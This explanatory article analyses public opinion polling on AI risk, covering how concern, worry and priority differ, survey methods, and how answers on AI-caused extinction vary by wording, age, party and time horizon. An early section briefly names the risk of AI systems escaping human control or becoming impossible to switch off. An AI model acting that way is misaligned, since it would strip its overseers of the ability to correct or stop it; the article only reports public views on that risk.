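# Public worry about AI: how common it is, whether it is rational, and what it does to people

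## What do people mean when they say they worry about AI?

Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Polling shifted towards human survival in September 2026, after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

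This figure may not mean that three in four people are frightened. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that she is concerned about human extinction and then not think about it again for months. To interpret the figure, we need to know what people might be afraid of, what mental state the question measures, and how the pollster arrived at the number.

### What there is to be afraid of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, groups the risks by how they arise. People may misuse AI for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons. AI systems may malfunction, either by being unreliable or by escaping human control ("loss of control"). The spread of AI through society may disrupt labour markets or erode people's autonomy, even if every system works as its makers intended. More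 than one of these risks could lead to extinction, for example through an engineered disease or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

Some polls ask separately about different ways AI could cause harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports more worry about people using AI models to harm others than about the models acting on their own to harm people. But these fears often overlap. In Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, those who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with statements about biased algorithms and violations of privacy. A general question about AI therefore combines all these fears in one number, and researchers can't separate them afterwards.

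The gravest fears mostly concern AI more capable than today's, and the terms for such AI are loosely defined. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do, but people dispute how close the match must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists both definitions among others and rejects most of them, partly on the ground that human abilities are not general either. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may just be using different definitions.

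Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with some 71,000 signatures, opposes a rush to build it and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an *existential risk* as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover. An empire that lasted forever could qualify even if humanity survived, so a poll question about the end of humanity covers only part of existential risk.

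Survey answers about AI can also be hard to interpret because they depend on both the question's time horizon and the respondent's timeline. A *time horizon* is the span of years a survey question covers. For instance, Pew Research Center asks what AI will do to the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. A *timeline* is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years can consistently see little danger within 10 years and a great deal within 50.

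### One respondent, five answers

If a pollster asks Ruth, a hypothetical 58-year-old bookkeeper, how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity this century, she might say one in ten. Her answer is a *probability judgement*, a belief about the world that she could hold whatever her mood.

The pollster then asks Ruth how concerned she is about the possibility, and she answers "very". *Concern* is what a person reports when a survey asks how concerned they are, and Ruth's answer could mean several things. She may think extinction is likely enough to be troubling. She may only mean that it would be terrible if it happened, however unlikely it is. Or she may want the pollster to know that she takes serious things seriously. She could mean any of these without feeling distressed. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* (Stewart, 2021) follows earlier researchers in saying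 that broad concern about the climate "can be expressed without any particular motivational or emotional content".

*Worry* is something a person does repeatedly and without enjoying it. Stewart uses a definition from the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues, in which worry is a chain of negative and fairly uncontrollable thoughts through which a person tries to solve a problem that may turn out badly. Ruth thinks about AI and extinction perhaps twice a year, when the news brings it up, and then gets on with her day. She would score near the bottom of any scale that measures how often people worry. Many Americans seem to be like her. In early 2025, 56% told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI "only a little bit" or "not at all".

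Researchers have often failed to distinguish concern from worry. Stewart found that several teams had measured concern about climate change by asking people how much they worried, and that all six studies under review relied on a single question, sometimes repeated. Stewart's own scale has ten items, nearly all of which contain the word "worry" and ask about the respondent's own experience.

Worry is also narrower than anxiety, which in Stewart's account combines worried thoughts about some diffuse future threat with bodily symptoms such as sweating and a racing heart. Fear is the quick, intense response to a danger close at hand. (*AI anxiety*, a term from the research literature, is looser than any of these: it covers fear or unease about AI in general, and the questionnaires for it usually take in jobs and learning as well.)

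*Clinical anxiety* is a medical condition. According to *Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, people are diagnosed with that disorder only if they have found it difficult to control worry on most days for at least six months. They must also have at least three of six symptoms: restlessness, fatigue, trouble concentrating, irritability, muscle tension and problems with sleep. Ruth does not meet these criteria. There is no separate diagnosis for worry about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review by Jo (2026), treats AI anxiety as a stress response that can amplify a patient's existing troubles. Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear reflects realistic risks or has grown out of proportion to them. That is hard to judge when the fear is of extinction, because specialists in AI disagree about the size of the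 risk.

The last of these is *priority*, meaning how high a person ranks an issue against others. Gallup (2026), the US polling company, measures it with an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Ruth still thinks the same about extinction, but she can give only one answer, and she says prices because they bother her every week at the till. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the same pattern in the wider public, where strong regulation of AI has broad support but people rank AI low against other issues.

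Some direct evidence, though not about AI, suggests that people can consider an issue important without being equally worried about it. *Threat and Worry (Often) Go Together; Salience Stands Apart* (Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,863 Dutch people rated twelve issues, including climate change, crime and inflation, on seven-point scales. Respondents rated all twelve higher for importance than for worry. Worry was more closely correlated with a sense of threat (0.70 on average, where 1 is a perfect match) than with importance (0.58).

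Part of the gap between importance and worry may arise because the importance question asked about problems facing the Netherlands, while the worry question asked about consequences for the respondent personally. The gap was widest for the housing shortage. The average respondent was 52, and many presumably already had a home and saw the shortage as more the country's problem than their own. Respondents could also rate all twelve issues as very important, which Gallup's question does not allow.

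The opposite of Ruth's profile is also possible. A student might put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still lie awake over it three nights a week.

### How to read a poll

How a pollster finds respondents matters because a few thousand people stand in for millions. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how Pew ran its June 2026 survey on AI. Pew draws home addresses at random from a postal file, invites one adult per household to join a standing panel, and then samples from the panel. Of the 4,069 panel members it approached that month, 3,488 answered, or 86%. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the original invitation or has since left the panel. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education, party and other traits. If people who join panels feel differently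 about AI for reasons unrelated to those traits, weighting won't correct the resulting bias.

The *margin of error* accounts only for chance in who gets selected. Pew reports a margin of 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, which means that if it repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would be within 1.8 points of what the same method would find if it reached everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 0.98/√*n*, which is 1.7 points here, and weighting raises it slightly. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 2.8 points for the 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners in the same survey.

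The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. If both surveys had a margin of error of 1.8 points, the margin on the change would be about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2), so the 2-point rise could easily be due to chance.

Different groups can respond very differently to the same statement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used this sentence. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The surveys also differed in date and setting, so they don't establish that students are less worried than voters.

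Wording matters at least as much. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a poll that the news outlet Politico published two weeks before the Quinnipiac release. Respondents chose between levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% picked "moderate" or higher. That figure is the share of people who think the risk is at least moderate, while Quinnipiac's 73% is the share who say they are concerned, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that public fear rose between the two polls.

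Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample more than once. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes this kind of comparison, using answers from 2023 and 2026 about concern that AI will cause the end of humanity. Pew's yearly series comes close, but according to a footnote, the 2021 version opened with an explanation of what AI programs do and the later versions did not, so December 2022 is the safer starting point.

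### What experiments and one-time studies can show

A *survey experiment* can partly explain opinions that an ordinary poll only describes. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the text.

In a 2025 Rethink Priorities survey, some respondents rated a plain statement of ethical concerns about AI, such as bias and privacy, while others rated a version that set those concerns above more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, the plain statement averaged 1.4 and the comparative one 1.0, so the comparison itself seems to have put some people off. Respondents answered within minutes of reading the statements, so a follow-up would have to test whether the effect lasts a week or survives an argument.

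Researchers can't randomly assign people to worry about AI, so they often study worry and wellbeing with a *cross-sectional study*, which measures everyone once and looks for things that go together. Jo cites one of 217 Romanian adults, in which people with more AI-related stress also reported more anxiety, and differences in stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The stress may have made people anxious, anxious people may find AI more stressful, or an insecure job may have caused both. A single measurement can't distinguish between these explanations. The questionnaire also asked about stress from technology in general, so it is unclear how much of the stress was about AI. Researchers who follow the same people over months can at least see whether the stress or the anxiety came first.

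### Three questions in one

People who ask whether worry about AI is rational or harmful are usually asking several things at once. They may want to know whether the worry is warranted, meaning that the danger is real and about as large as the worrier thinks. Philosophers call such an emotion "fitting". Only evidence about AI can settle whether the worry is warranted, and its effect on the worrier's sleep is a separate question.

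They may want to know whether the worry is useful. On Stewart's account, moderate worry keeps a person's attention on a threat and helps them think about what to do, while excessive worry leads to repetitive thoughts and poorer problem-solving. They may also want to know how much the worry harms the person's sleep, concentration and social life.

The answers need not match. Ruth's estimate of one in ten may be exactly right, but it doesn't distress her or move her to act. The student who lies awake over a one-in-a-thousand chance suffers a great deal, and may be the one who writes to Congress.

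## How many people worry about AI, and how much does it matter to them?

Most surveys of opinion about AI measure it at only one point in time, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable figures as rare. The best exception for opinion about AI in general is the question about excitement and concern in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

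| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so many Americans first used or heard about such a tool during these months. This is the obvious explanation for the rise, although the survey results aren't enough to confirm it. As concern rose, the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. The share who are mainly concerned has hardly changed since 2023, although AI has become far more capable.

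Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly in the first two years, but among adults under 30 it has kept rising. In June 2026 it reached 55%, the first majority in that age group, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI, including its effect on jobs, worsened most among young adults this year.

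Pew's question is about the use of AI in daily life, so we can learn little from it about fear of extinction. YouGov has asked about extinction directly since April 2023, when it reported that 19% of 20,810 US adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the share who were very or somewhat concerned at 43% that November. A year later it had fallen to 36%, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. By the start of April 2026 it was back up to 45% (YouGov, 2026).

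The latest poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, and the 2024 poll surveyed about as many people. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5.4 points between two such polls, so the nine-point rise from 2024 to 2026 is probably real. But it only returned concern to its 2023 level. Gallup reports a similar pattern, in which attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026.

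The answers did change in another way. Between November 2023 and April 2026, the share who were not very or not at all concerned about extinction fell from 47% to 38%, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. Some people who used to dismiss the idea may have become undecided. (The 2026 survey was also much longer and covered only citizens, which could have affected how many people chose "not sure".)

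YouGov asked again in 2026 and published the comparison in September. Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely change their figure by more than about eight points.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the first half of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialised in pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model on huge amounts of text, images and code. He was little known outside the industry. Coxon said that former colleagues at both companies "earnestly believe that [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Joe Benton, who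 had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, gave a similar warning.

AI researchers had said similar things for years, but never with this much effect. Within days the heads of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering. Some critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

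In a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, about half of Americans said they thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports both figures.

### Why the polls gave such different numbers

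In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival. On 21 October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Opinion probably didn't change that much in five weeks.

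Much of the spread comes from which answers each poll combines in its headline figure. Politico's 63% includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and Quinnipiac's 73% includes the 35% who were only somewhat concerned. ABC News counted only people who saw a high risk. The results are much closer if we count only the strongest answers in each poll.

| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Strongest answers | With milder answers added |
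|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 37% "significant" or "almost certain" | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73% |
| ABC News | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | – |

The spread among the three polls shrinks from 40 points to five. The comparison is rough, since a "significant" risk may not be the same as a "high" one. Still, somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously that autumn, and perhaps another third took it somewhat seriously.

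Answers also depend on how the question describes the danger. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can accept that statement, because a threat may never come true. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, as the radio station WIOD (2023) reported. Those figures are close to Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026, so the later result is weak evidence of sudden alarm.

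YouGov regularly asks whether people are concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is stronger wording than Quinnipiac's. In April 2026, only 18% were very concerned. Another 18% chose "not sure", an option YouGov offers, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer on human survival. If we leave out the undecided, 54% were concerned in YouGov's April poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's September poll. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, differences in how the two pollsters find and interview people, and any change in opinion that Coxon and others caused between the polls. We can't separate these causes using these two polls alone.

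When surveys ask how concerned people are about extinction from AI, some people answer based on how likely they think it is, and others based on how bad it would be. The more people answer the second way, the more the results overstate how likely the public thinks extinction is.

Answers vary just as much when polls ask how likely extinction is. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the technology site Android Central. Seven months later, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, and only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The samples differ somewhat, but not enough to explain why one figure is about twice the other. Perhaps some people took "destroy humanity" to mean ruining our way of life, while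 "go extinct" can only mean that everyone dies. In the Yahoo poll, 60% also thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer, so many respondents must have called both outcomes likely.

This suggests many people have no settled opinion about AI and extinction and work out an answer when a pollster asks. In YouGov's April survey, 22% of people without a college degree were unsure whether they were concerned about it, compared with 10% of graduates.

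### Did the warnings raise concern, and did it last?

The best test would be to ask the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac repeated a broader question, and in September 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. So the warnings don't seem to have turned people against AI in general. They could still have made extinction feel more likely, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and also believe that its successors may kill everyone.

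YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. But worry already increasing by then may have had other causes, such as the changes that Gallup and YouGov had found in the United States earlier in the year.

Worry was still widespread in October. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. Neither poll repeated a question from September, so they don't show whether concern had changed since then.

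There is even less evidence for November. No American pollster appears to have repeated any of the September questions that month. The polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November and asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported that 59% called the fears justified and 31% exaggerated. The fear was therefore common in Russia two months after Coxon resigned, but without an earlier Russian figure, we can't tell whether it had grown or faded.

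### Concern without priority

Voters in the poll by The Argument also named their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it as one of their two issues.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% thought extinction likely and also ranked AI that high. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with roughly 4 in 73, or about 5%, of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

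This is partly because the question lets people choose only two issues, and they may choose ones like prices and health care. But if that were the only reason, voters who expect extinction should still choose AI much more often than those who don't.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls showed that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but didn't show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. People may also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that job losses were his main concern about AI. He also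 brought up *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A person who believes that may see little point in making extinction a voting issue.

It's also possible that many people who say extinction is likely don't believe it the way they believe that rents are high. If they did, the belief should change something else about them, such as how they vote, and apparently it doesn't. I expect all three explanations apply to some voters, but one poll can't show how many each applies to. The September warnings came three months after the poll and may have moved AI up people's lists.

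How much people worry about AI in their daily lives is another measure of how much it matters to them. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults about this worry in April 2023, and *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) asked 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. In the 2024 survey, 19% didn't worry at all, 41% worried only a little, 27% a fair amount, 11% a lot, and 3% nearly all the time.

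Worry had grown modestly since 2023. Jamie E and Moss express the change as a *probability of superiority*, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 2024 survey would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from an earlier survey. With no change, it would be 50%. It was 58% compared with April 2023 and 56% compared with June 2023.

In the summer of 2024, about one American in seven worried about AI a lot or nearly all the time, whether over jobs, privacy or survival. A few months later, 36% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Even if that 36% included everyone who worried a lot, more than half of those concerned about extinction did not worry a lot about AI for any reason. They may have worried a fair amount or, like Ruth, hardly at all.

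YouGov came closer to measuring emotion in April 2026, when it let respondents pick any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared", and women did so more often than men (27% against 19%).

### How extinction compares with other fears

People who worry about AI mostly worry about things other than extinction. Of the 15 other harms in the same YouGov survey, misleading fake video and audio worried people most, with 63% very concerned. The reinforcement of social biases worried them least, but 37% were still very concerned about it, twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. Extinction also came last among the risks reported in the October ABC News poll, where 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing.

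It is still remarkable that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. People may well rank fake videos above extinction because they have already seen them. We can't tell from a ranking by concern whether they think fake videos would be worse.

People also think of other causes of extinction before AI. In YouGov's surveys of several Western countries, between 53% and 65% of people put nuclear war among the three most likely causes, while between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI. In the 2023 American poll, at least four other possible causes concerned more people than AI did.

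Lists of fears can make AI look more important than it is to most people. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of many things, and in April 2026 it included AI for the first time. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that harm to politics from AI came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and harm to the economy from AI came seventh, with 49.7%. Only government corruption (61.1%) and American involvement in a new world war (58%) ranked above the political fear. Slightly fewer people (51.8%) feared that a loved one would fall seriously ill.

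It is hard to believe that half of Americans spend as much energy on AI and politics as on the health of their families. People can say they are very afraid of everything on a list, but when they have to name their two top issues, only 6% name AI.

### Age and politics

Whether young or old people worry more about AI depends on the question. In the ABC News poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were also more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. But when Jamie E and Moss asked in 2024, older people were more likely to agree that AI poses serious dangers. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 53% of people aged 65 and over said they were concerned about advances in AI, compared with 39% of those under 30.

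Age made little difference to concern about extinction. In that survey, 43% of people under 45 were very or somewhat concerned, as were 48% of those aged 45 to 64, the lowest and highest shares of any age group. The youngest group had only 282 respondents, so its margin of error is at least 5.8 points, and the age groups may not differ at all. Young Americans' growing pessimism therefore seems to be more about work and what AI does to people than about human survival. In the ABC News poll, 67% of adults under 50 saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, five points more than among all adults.

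Worry about AI now varies more by politics than by age, although in 2023 it hardly varied by politics. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race. In a comparison YouGov published in September, the share of liberals who were concerned was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives. The gap is wider partly because comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out the moderates in both parties. Still, ABC News's October poll also found a wide gap between the parties, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

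One plausible reason is that voters followed politicians' views. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and many people have no firm opinion on the subject, so they may adopt the view of a leader they trust. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but none of these polls tested it.

The split between Trump and Harris voters is only partial. In the Politico poll, The Blaze reports, 17% of each group thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Nearly all the difference was in the next category down, where 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. CBS News polled that same week on AI harming people and found that views didn't closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

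### Other countries

In Russia, worry about AI rises with age, the reverse of the recent American pattern. In the November poll, the share of people who thought that fears of losing control of AI were justified rose with each age group, from 49% of those aged 18 to 29 to 68% of those over 60. Wording may partly explain the difference between the countries, because the Russian question is about control of AI and the American ones are mostly about its effects on society. Still, the Russian results suggest that young people aren't necessarily the more worried group.

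Politico's poll in mid-September covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, reports that 50.8% of Britons, 50.2% of Canadians, 48.3% of the French, 47.7% of Americans and 45.1% of Germans see risks from AI. This is probably a mistake, because the American figure is far below the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk but matches the 48% who wanted to pause AI development. The percentages most likely show support for a pause, so they can't be used to determine which country is most afraid.

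### Bad for society, less bad for me

More Americans expect AI to harm society than expect it to harm them personally. In the ABC News poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them personally. The gap was wider in YouGov's April survey, where 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives.

In YouGov's poll, fewer people expected negative effects on themselves than on society. More thought the effects on their own lives would be neither good nor bad (28%, compared with 17% for society), and more were unsure. The share expecting positive effects was 31% for both, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from people expecting to do better than others. People also expected AI to affect them less, with 61% saying it would affect society a lot and only 19% saying the same of their own lives. ABC News reported almost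 everyone as choosing either "good" or "bad", which may be why its gap between society and self was smaller.

Views about jobs follow the same pattern. In the YouGov survey, 64% of Americans thought AI would reduce the total number of jobs in the country. Among people with jobs, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. These answers can all be right, since AI could eliminate many jobs while most workers keep theirs.

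Extinction, by contrast, would kill everyone alive at the time. Yet 45% of the people in that survey were concerned that AI would end the human race, and only 28% expected AI to be bad for them, so at least 17% were concerned about extinction but didn't expect AI to be bad for them. Some of them may think extinction is terrible but unlikely, and others may expect it to happen after they are dead.

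## Does concern depend on how far ahead people are asked to look?

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 included a date, the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

Most of the polls that followed didn't specify a date. A person who told Politico that the risk was significant could have been thinking of 2030 or 2300, and the 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct may also have had very different dates in mind. We therefore can't tell from these polls how many Americans believe what Coxon said.

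The most useful surveys with dates are from spring and summer 2023. They can show how answers change with the time horizon, but they are too old to show what people expect now.

### Extinction by a given date

In April 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame. Seventeen percent said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities found these figures surprisingly high and suspected that some respondents were thinking of the very distant future. Later that month it asked 2,444 US adults, recruited through the online study website Prolific, about extinction from AI within the next 10 years and within the next 50. It used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population.

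Nine percent of respondents thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Older respondents gave lower estimates than younger ones.

People might have hidden their real views for fear of sounding unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess how many Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who actually gave that answer. Some respondents may have understated their own fears, but they may also have overestimated other people's.

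In the same month, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years and a million years. Eighteen percent thought this at least somewhat likely within 10 years, and 51% within 1,000 years. Many people were unsure, and 16% were unsure even about the next 10 years.

Of the AI figures from that April, only the 9% within 10 years and the 22% within 50 are directly comparable, because Rethink Priorities asked both questions in one survey with the same answer options. YouGov's figure of 44% at any time includes everyone who answered "somewhat likely". Some of those people might have chosen "slightly likely" from Rethink Priorities' list, which would have left them out of the 22%. Part of the jump from 22% to 44% could therefore come from the different answer options.

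Few surveys from 2025 and 2026 ask about human extinction within a set period. The Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys awareness of AI risk, asks roughly 300 Americans to name, without prompting, the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in another survey in 2026. The 10-point rise between the last two surveys is probably real, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven points with samples this small. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34%, however, because some respondents don't take the questions seriously.

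These answers show whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction, but a person can name AI and still consider extinction very unlikely. Because the horizon is always 100 years, the series can't show whether a different horizon would change the answers.

A time limit could still affect which dangers people choose. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, with no time limit. Only 16% picked AI, while 22% picked a meteor or asteroid. An asteroid is a more sensible answer for all of future time than for the next 100 years, which might help explain why more people named AI in the Observatory's survey that December. Prolific's users may also think about AI more than other Americans do, so comparing the two surveys doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

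### Why the 50-year figure has to be higher

Because the next 50 years include the next 10, anyone who thinks there is some chance of extinction within 10 years must think the chance within 50 is at least as large. A *cumulative probability*, the chance that something happens before a deadline, can't fall as the deadline moves later. A higher answer for a later deadline therefore doesn't show that a person thinks the later years are more dangerous.

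Suppose a respondent, Daniel, puts the chance of extinction at 9% within 10 years and 22% within 50. To compare the two estimates, we can convert each into a yearly chance. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, *h*, then humanity survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of extinction within *T* years is therefore *P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which gives *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

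| Period | Daniel's chance of extinction | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 9% | 0.94% |
| Next 50 years | 22% | 0.50% |
| Years 11 to 50, if humanity survives the first 10 | 14% | 0.38% |

The last row comes from dividing the chance of surviving 50 years by the chance of surviving 10. That is 0.78/0.91, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of extinction in the 40 years between.

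So Daniel thinks each of the next 10 years is about two and a half times as dangerous as each of the 40 after them. If he thought every year was equally dangerous, he would answer 38% to the 50-year question. Only an answer above 38% would mean he expected the later years to be more dangerous on average.

But it's possible that no respondent answered as Daniel did. The survey's 9% and 22% are shares of people, and they can't be converted into yearly rates of extinction. Each share depends on how many people's estimates reach "moderately likely", and we don't know the lowest probability each person would describe that way.

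The survey's shares, 9% for 10 years and 22% for 50 years, could arise even if everyone thought the danger was the same each year. For example, if everyone called a chance of 20% or more "moderately likely", people who put the risk above 2.2% a year would call extinction moderately likely within 10 years. People who put it between 0.45% and 2.2% would do so only for 50 years. The survey would find these shares if 9% of the public were in the first group and 13% in the second. Other beliefs would produce the same shares, including a belief that the danger will grow.

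About 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, only 13 points more than the share who thought so for the next 10 years. If most people had thought of AI as a serious danger that was still a few decades away, the 50-year figure should have been much higher.

### When people give actual probabilities

Converting answers to yearly rates makes more sense when respondents give percentages. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but a minority of very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have answered exactly zero.

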